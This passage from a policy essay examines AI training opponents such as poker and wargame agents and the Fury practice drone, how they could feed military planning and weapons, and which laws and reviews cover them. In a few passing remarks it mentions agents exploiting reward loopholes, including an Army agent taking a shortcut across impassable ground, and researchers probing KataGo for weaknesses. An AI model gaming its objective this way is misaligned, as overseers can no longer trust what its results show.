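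The Army had similar hopes. It had given Sandholm's university laboratory more than $100,000 a year for three years, according to Quartz. For the later poker program Pluribus, the Army and the National Science Foundation paid for the mathematical modelling, while Facebook paid for the poker-specific work. Purush Iyer of the Army Research Office told the U.S. Army's news service that poker was an accessible example of a problem in which nobody knows what an adversary can or will do. He considered the research relevant to cybersecurity and to how a country arranges its defences.

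In 2018 Sandholm founded Strategy Robot to develop this technology for wargames and military simulations. The company won an Army contract worth up to $10 million over two years. According to Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme*, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that tries to bring commercial technology into the armed forces quickly, awarded the contract to find out how the algorithms could work in military simulations.

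Strategy Robot's software has now returned to games as an opponent for people to practise against. The Marine Corps scheduled its online "Mindgame" tournament for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to fight the company's AI in a commercial wargame whose forces include drone swarms and aircraft carriers. The organisers promised an enemy that does not follow a script and adjusts its strategy as the game unfolds (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*).

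That description comes from an announcement meant to attract players, and the tournament has just opened. Its results could show whether the AI beats officers at this game, but not whether the officers become better commanders.

### Why a good enemy is also a planner

An enemy of this kind is easy to use for planning because the same calculation produces good strategies for both sides. A small example shows why. Blue can attack from the north or the south, and Red can guard only one of them. Suppose a simulator gives these chances that Blue's attack succeeds:

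| | Red guards the north | Red guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| Blue attacks from the north | 30% | 90% |
| Blue attacks from the south | 60% | 20% |

If Blue always attacks from the north, Red will always guard it, so each side should be unpredictable. Let *p* be the chance that Blue attacks from the north. Blue's chance of success is then, in percent:

- 30*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 − 30*p* if Red guards the north
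- 90*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 70*p* if Red guards the south

These are equal when *p* is 0.4, and Blue then succeeds 48% of the time whatever Red does. By the same reasoning, Red's best strategy is to guard the north 70% of the time, which holds Blue to 48% whatever Blue does. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. Poker players can use the same kind of reasoning to find a bluffing rate that an opponent can't exploit.

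Self-play that finds the equilibrium gives a trainer the 70% needed to build an enemy that Blue cannot outguess, and it also gives a planner the 40% needed to work out what Blue should do. A company that has built the enemy this way has therefore done much of the work of building the planning tool.

The Pentagon wants tools of this kind. In May 2026 it invited proposals under *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (Department of Defense, 2026). A course of action is a military plan that a commander can choose or reject. The invitation, as posted on G2Xchange, a website about government contracts, describes an engine that uses self-play in detailed simulations to develop strategies for Red and Blue together. The engine's plans should be better than those of expert human planners, and the most important test is whether it can beat experienced red teams.

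Red teams, which normally test people's plans, would here test a machine's. The invitation doesn't mention Strategy Robot, and proposals were due in June, months before Mindgame began, so no applicant could have used the tournament's results. But applicants had to show how a working prototype performed against expert human teams, and a tournament against serving officers would produce that kind of evidence for any later competition.

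The department also wants commanders to understand why the engine recommends a plan. It asks for plans assembled from recognisable military parts instead of plans produced by a single large neural network. Instructors would value the same feature because they could explain to trainees how the enemy beat them.

The simulator's accuracy matters more in planning than in training. Suppose the original table gives an attack from an unguarded north a 90% chance of success, but the true chance is 60%. A planner who trusts the table will still attack from the north 40% of the time. An enemy who knows the true figures can always guard the south and hold Blue to a 36% success rate, when a better mix of attacks would have given Blue about 43%. A commander who acts on this error may lose people, whereas a trainee learns a slightly wrong lesson that an instructor may correct later.

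The invitation also covers only zero-sum games, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. Poker and many tactical fights fit that description, but a crisis between nuclear powers fits it poorly, because both sides would lose from a nuclear war and a zero-sum calculation can't represent an outcome that both want to avoid.

The U.S. Air Force is putting training and planning on one platform, WarMatrix. Air Force slides list analysts, warfighters and students among its users. They also list a tool that generates plans and another for game theory and reinforcement learning. On such a platform, a program that students fight in training could also help staff draw up a real plan, without anyone having to convert the program first.

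A second invitation, the Department of Defense's *Replanning for Evasive Autonomy to Counter Threats* (2026), extends from planning to controlling weapons or other drones. US Special Operations Command wants software that produces game-theoretic plans for both sides and can coordinate a swarm of at least 200 drones despite jamming, bad weather and enemy fire. The developer has to prepare it for a demonstration more than 100 nautical miles out at sea. Because the project is aimed at operations from the outset, it shows how the method might be used but isn't evidence that any training opponent has been used this way.

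### Borrowed tools and stored tactics

The clearest misuse of training tools is in cyber defence. Security companies sell software that imitates an intruder so that organisations can test whether their staff would notice a break-in and practise responding to one. Criminals have used the same kind of software, often stolen or illegally copied, to break into real networks. They could use it as a weapon without converting it because a convincing practice intrusion already uses techniques that work.

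The tools remain useful to defenders, because a team that has practised against one can recognise it and write software to detect it when a criminal uses it. Many criminals also write their own tools. A well-made commercial product mostly saves them time and lets less skilled people carry out attacks they couldn't have built themselves. Sellers can vet their customers, but this offers little protection once somebody has leaked a working copy.

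Opponents that learn create a less familiar problem, because they may store what they learn from the people who fight them. During its match against human professionals, for example, Libratus used a supercomputer overnight to learn from the previous day's play and repair weaknesses in its strategy. The Chinese air combat system that reportedly copied pilot Fang Guoyu's winning tactic seems to have learned in a similar way.

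Records of a training fight are valuable to the trainees and to their enemies for the same reasons. In Mindgame, players can question a language model about their own games, and it uses the data to point out their strengths and weaknesses, which could help them improve. If a foreign enemy obtained the same records, they would show how a group of American officers make decisions under pressure and where they go wrong.

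It is uncertain how much an outsider could do with such records. Even Maia4All, which can imitate a chess player from a handful of games, relies on what it has learned from many other players. A wargame tournament has no such background data, and its players face different forces and maps. An enemy could more easily learn habits that many officers share, such as committing reserves too early, than predict what one colonel will do.

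Stealing the opponent itself might be worse. If a foreign air force had a copy of an agent that flies like an American pilot, it could search the agent for weaknesses, as researchers did with KataGo. The pilots the agent imitates might share some of those weaknesses. An agent that flies like a foreign pilot would reveal less about American tactics, though it would show what American intelligence believes about that pilot's air force.

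Trainers can reduce this risk by separating the two kinds of data, so that the opponent keeps what it needs to set the right difficulty but not the record of who did what. Instructors could also reset the opponent after each course. But a reset opponent can't get harder as its trainees improve from year to year, and without old records, instructors can't compare one class with another.

### Do training programmes speed up weapons?

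Training could speed up a weapons programme in three ways. It can pay for equipment before anyone has approved a weapon. Practice fights can produce data that improve combat agents. People who have flown with or against autonomous aircraft for years may be more willing to trust them in war.

Money is the best supported of these for the Fury. When Blue Force started, the Air Force had no requirement for its reconnaissance jet, and the company paid for much of the early work with profits from its commercial business. The practice-enemy role brought in government money and a laboratory that wanted the aircraft. Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, said in 2023 that Blue Force was well ahead of most of the industry after four years of work, and that buying it would get the aircraft built sooner. Anduril had just bought the company, so Brose had reason to praise it, but his basic point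 is believable. Without a market for practice enemies, the Fury might not have been there for Anduril to buy.

That doesn't mean the Air Force would have had no combat drone. It ordered a rival design at the same time, the YFQ-42A, made by General Atomics and now named Vengeance. Lewis (2026), in *The First Combat Collaborative Aircrafts Out of the Lab*, traces both aircraft to projects at the Air Force Research Laboratory, and only the Fury's was for training:

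| | Fury (YFQ-44A) | Vengeance (YFQ-42A) |
|---|---|---|
| Original project | Bandit, an uncrewed practice enemy | Several types of drone built on one shared platform |
| First flight | October 2025 | February 2024, as the XQ-67A |
| Production contract | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Reported missile test | July 2026 | December 2026 |

The design that did not begin as a training opponent was flying 20 months earlier. The Fury fired a missile first, and in December the Vengeance became the first aircraft in the programme to fire one from an internal weapons bay, as Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. The matching contract dates are weaker evidence than they look, because the Air Force managed both aircraft on one timetable. Still, the programme had a suitable aircraft that was not developed from a training opponent. Australia was also flying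 its own uncrewed combat aircraft before Anduril bought Blue Force.

A second competitor can speed up a programme even when the first would probably have managed alone. If each company independently has a 60% chance of delivering on time, adding a second raises the Air Force's chance of getting at least one aircraft on time from 60% to 84%. The training project accounts for that increase only if no other company would have taken the Fury's place, but it seems likely that one would have, because so many manufacturers wanted to join the programme.

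The case for shared data is strong in theory. If uncrewed jets flew a tenth of the Air Force's 100,000 practice-enemy sorties, with two 40-minute fights per sortie, they would record more than 13,000 hours of combat practice against American pilots every year. According to The War Zone, learning from each sortie would have been a major part of the Fury's role as an aggressor. But no Fury had flown a training fight before the Air Force chose it for combat, so such data could not have sped up its selection.

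Even a real archive of training fights would be less useful for combat than its size suggests. Rules limit how close aircraft may come to each other in practice fights, and a drone imitating a Chinese J-20 would be practising Chinese tactics. It would learn a great deal about how American pilots react, but an American combat drone will have to fight opponents who aren't American.

When the Fury was still a practice enemy, its supporters argued that flying it in training would build trust in uncrewed fighters. Andrew Van Timmeren, a former F-22 pilot who worked for Blue Force, said in 2022 that nobody had operated an uncrewed fighter before, so air traffic controllers didn't know how to handle one and mechanics didn't know how to maintain one. He argued that they could learn at low risk during training flights, and that the combat programme could grow from what they learned.

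This plan is also out of date, because the Air Force is now building that trust within the combat programme itself. In July 2026 a Fury flew in formation with F-35s during an exercise with a unit set up to experiment with the new aircraft, although the F-35 pilots did not control it. An earlier training role might have made such flights easier, but the Air Force went ahead without one.

For aircraft, then, the reply that the weapons would have been built anyway is mostly right. The training project probably had more effect on which company built one of the drones, and what that drone looked like, than on when the Air Force got its first drone. AIR doesn't support the claim that training work sped up the weapons at all, because DARPA was funding combat autonomy from the start.

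The claim is more convincing for software, where much less separates the two uses. A company that sells a wargame enemy to a staff college gets paid to improve it and learns how it performs against experienced people. Its customers get used to losing to the software, and some will later decide whether to trust its advice. The Pentagon is also paying for planning engines directly, so training is not the only reason they are being developed. But there are few chances to test a planning engine in a real war, and games against people are one of the few ways to show how well it works.

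Training helps attackers most directly through cyber tools, because a criminal who copies one gets a finished product that somebody else has paid to develop and test. In the military cases, the similarity between practice and use also has a benefit. Armed forces that intend to field autonomous aircraft or planning software anyway can find its faults in an exercise, where a bad decision loses only a simulated ship. If the Air Force had first flown the Fury as a practice enemy for several years, the aircraft might have reached combat units later but with more of its faults known.

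## Which rules cover training opponents?

No single law governs training opponents. The rules depend on where an opponent runs and what it controls. For example, an agent might learn to dogfight in a commercial flight game, move to a military simulator, then fly a test jet and finally an armed drone. Its policy could be nearly the same file at every step, but different officials would be responsible for it each time.

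| Where the agent runs | Main rules that begin to apply | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial game | Consumer law, and the EU AI Act if sold in the EU | Nobody in advance |
| Military simulator | Export controls on military training equipment | The US State Department, if it leaves the country |
| Unarmed test aircraft | Flight safety rules | The air force's test and airworthiness officials |
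| Armed drone that picks its own targets | The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | Three senior Pentagon officials, twice |

### From game to simulator

The EU AI Act, Europe's general law on AI, sorts systems by risk. The European Commission gives AI in video games as an example of the lowest tier, which carries few or no special duties. Article 2 excludes AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the studio makes a separate version only for an air force, the Act does not cover that version, even though it practises with realistic missiles.

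Export controls apply at this stage. The US Munitions List names the military goods that need a licence to leave the country. Its category for military training equipment includes simulators that reproduce a crew station or weapon of a listed item, such as a fighter's cockpit, and software for simulating battle management, military test scenarios or the effects of listed weapons. Emailing such software abroad counts as an export.

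The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export controls, has a similar munitions list. The list covers equipment for military training and for simulating military scenarios, along with simulation software specially designed for military use. Each country makes its own licensing decisions.

Both lists fit a complete simulator better than the agent inside it. A policy trained for a military simulator may count as controlled software even if a nearly identical one trained for a game does not. A company that is unsure can ask the State Department for a ruling. But an air force doesn't need an export licence to copy a policy between its own domestic bases.

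The main American policy on weapons that choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It applies only to weapons, so it does not cover a simulated pilot, however skilled.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities. A program that plays the intruder on a practice network therefore doesn't go through the directive's review, even though this kind of training opponent needs the least conversion for real use. The directive still wouldn't cover the program if the Pentagon later used it to attack a real network, though the law of war would apply to the attack.

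### From simulator to test aircraft

Unarmed aircraft are also outside the directive, even if they fly themselves. An uncrewed practice jet, as the Fury was originally meant to be, could carry the agent and fly mock combat against American pilots every day without a senior weapons review. Test and airworthiness officials would have to clear the flights. Their main concern is whether the jet might crash or leave its airspace, and they don't have to consider what else the agent could do.

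Early experiments towards a weapon have similar freedom. The directive's text covers the design, development and testing of autonomous weapons. But Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that it does not cover science and technology work. That stage includes laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) placed the Collaborative Combat Aircraft in that stage at the time.

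The first review comes before "formal development". For a major programme, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision to begin engineering a product. For smaller programmes, it starts after a preliminary design review. By then, an agent may have spent years in simulators and test aircraft.

### When the drone picks its own targets

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, but that some kinds need approval from senior leaders.

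The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve formal development. They check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. They also check that the drone will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

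A second approval is required before fielding, and for this one the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. By then the developers need results from realistic tests, including tests against possible enemy countermeasures, and must show that they can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. "Fielding" means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so an armed drone could take part in exercises for years before it needed the second approval.

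Whether these reviews apply depends on who picks the target. If the pilot of a crewed fighter tells the drone to attack a particular flight of four enemy aircraft, the directive treats the drone as semi-autonomous, because a person chose a specific group. If the pilot tells it to attack any J-20 it finds, the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon, because an aircraft type is not a specific group. The same control policy could fly the drone in both cases. A drone intended only for the first kind of order needs no senior review, but adding a mode for the second normally requires one.

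The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the field by attacking equipment. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon could count as "defending" a drone in enemy territory. The limit to equipment is also vague, since an enemy tank or fighter jet usually has people inside.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed a review. When campaigners asked again in 2023, it would not comment on specific weapons, so outsiders have little evidence of how strict the reviewers are.

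Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. This duty begins with the "study" of a weapon, earlier than the Pentagon's first review. Because it also covers methods, a state might have to review a new tactic it learned from a simulated enemy before adopting it, even if the agent was never used outside the simulator. But each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol, although Pentagon policy requires legal reviews.

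### Rules in revision

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The approvals described here follow the directive's January 2023 text, so the update may change who has to sign and when.

US Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defense secretary that a rapid update could put service members and allies at risk, and asked what the Pentagon would do if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. Yearly reviews, however, could help the directive keep up with agents that change much faster than a policy written to last a decade.

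The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would put the existing review process into law and require records of how a weapon selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository included incidents from exercises, reviewers could learn about an agent's recurring faults before anyone armed it.

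The draft would assign much of the testing to an office whose proposed budget the Pentagon had cut by two-thirds. It would also ban autonomy or AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not in choosing nuclear targets. Neither provision would affect a language model that launches simulated missiles in a wargame.

### What happens when somebody copies the policy?

The rules apply to weapons, exports and deployments, but a trained agent can move from one use to another without immediately involving any of these. For example, an engineer might copy the agent from a training centre's simulator to a weapons laboratory in the same country. The file crosses no border, no drone enters service, and formal development may still be years away. The directive does not require anyone to approve the copy.

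Current American policy encourages this kind of reuse. The White House memorandum calls for AI that can support several missions where possible, and for defence and intelligence agencies to exchange models and data, so one agency could use what another has built and tested. But the directive binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

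If the Pentagon develops a drone that uses a copied policy to select and attack targets, the drone needs the usual approvals, wherever the policy came from. Adding the policy to an approved drone requires a new review if the algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so people could disagree about whether an agent that engineers retrain every night needs a new review.

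The reviewers may also lack a good record of what the agent was rewarded for, which opponents it fought and what loopholes it exploited. The Pentagon's ethical principles call for auditable data sources and documentation, but a training centre has little reason to keep such records for years if it expects the agent to remain a simulated enemy.

Planning software is harder to classify. A wargame opponent that starts recommending real plans may never become a weapon system, because a person still gives the orders. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the chain of software leading from finding a target to attacking it should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would cover a program that assigns targets to drones, but perhaps not one that only suggests attacking from the north. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*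 (Tan, 2026) finds that people already disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and a wider definition would create more points of disagreement.

### Developers' terms and international promises

A language model that plays an enemy government is usually subject to its developer's terms of use. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, but its October 2025 policy still forbids using its services to develop, buy or use weapons. Anthropic's general terms also forbid designing weapons, though it can agree to different terms with government customers. Both companies' terms seem to allow wargames, because these normally involve no real weapons. Meta's terms for its downloadable Llama models are stricter and forbid military and warfare uses, with exceptions for the US government and some allies. That seems to rule out simulated enemies for other armies, but Meta cannot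 easily see what people do with a model on their own computers.

Developers' limits on the use of their models may also fail with the Pentagon, the largest military customer. In early 2026, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology firm. The Pentagon now wants its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The June memorandum, assessed by Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use.

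The government's concern is reasonable, because a supplier that could switch off a model during a war would have power over the people relying on it. But if suppliers can't set limits, they can't stop a model they sold for exercises from being used to plan attacks, and only the government's own rules would separate the two uses.

International declarations cover more kinds of military AI but have no legal force. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to test systems rigorously throughout their life and, if the systems keep learning, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. A training opponent that adapts to its trainees could fall under both provisions. However, the declaration has no specific rule about training opponents, and its references to training are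 mainly about teaching people to understand the AI they use.

In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, supported a further declaration calling for risk assessments and robust testing. The United States and China did not join. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons. However, a treaty limited to weapons could leave out agents that fight only in simulators.

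A public register can record such agents without regulating them. The OECD's *Chinese AI Fighter Pilots Routinely Defeat Human Pilots in Simulated Dogfights* is an entry in a monitor that tracks AI incidents and hazards reported in the news. It classes China's simulated pilots as a hazard, not an incident, because nobody has come to harm but similar systems might later fly real fighters. AI generated the summary and the reasoning, and the OECD does not present them as its official view. The entry is useful for finding cases, but it places no duty on China and doesn't show that anyone has used the agents in a real aircraft.

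### Should review begin earlier?

The best argument for earlier review is that an agent's training shapes behaviour that later tests may miss. A reviewer who saw only a finished agent's win rate would have missed both KataGo's weakness and the Army commander's shortcut across impassable ground. Early review could also save work, because developers can change a reward or remove a dangerous ability before other teams depend on it.

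A clear review procedure can help developers. When the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that the old version had required reviews without explaining how to get one. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that the new version would facilitate autonomous weapons. A similar procedure for training opponents could speed up their conversion into autonomous weapons, so people who want fewer of these weapons have reason to be wary of it.

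The main argument against reviewing every learning opponent is the time it would take. Suppose one in 1,000 ends up in a weapon and each review takes 40 hours. Reviewers would spend 40,000 hours for each one that does, almost all of it on games, research projects and ordinary exercises. Small studios would suffer most, and trainers might go back to predictable scripts to avoid the paperwork.

Early reviewers would also struggle to answer the directive's questions, because they can't judge whether a weapon will stay within a set area or spare people who are not targets until someone has chosen the weapon, its sensors and its targets. Their approval would soon be out of date, because an agent can change a great deal between a simulator and a drone.

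It would be better to start oversight when someone moves a trained policy into a real vehicle or a tool for planning real operations. The team that built the agent could pass on a short record of its rewards, practice opponents, data and known failures, and the new owner could then check whether a full review is due. The Pentagon already wants programmes to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, so this would extend an existing practice. Game studios would have nothing to file unless they supplied such a project.

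This kind of record wouldn't stop a determined agency or a thief. A government could keep it secret, and teams might leave out embarrassing failures. But it would give reviewers evidence they currently aren't guaranteed to get, and it would take a small fraction of the work needed to review every simulated enemy.
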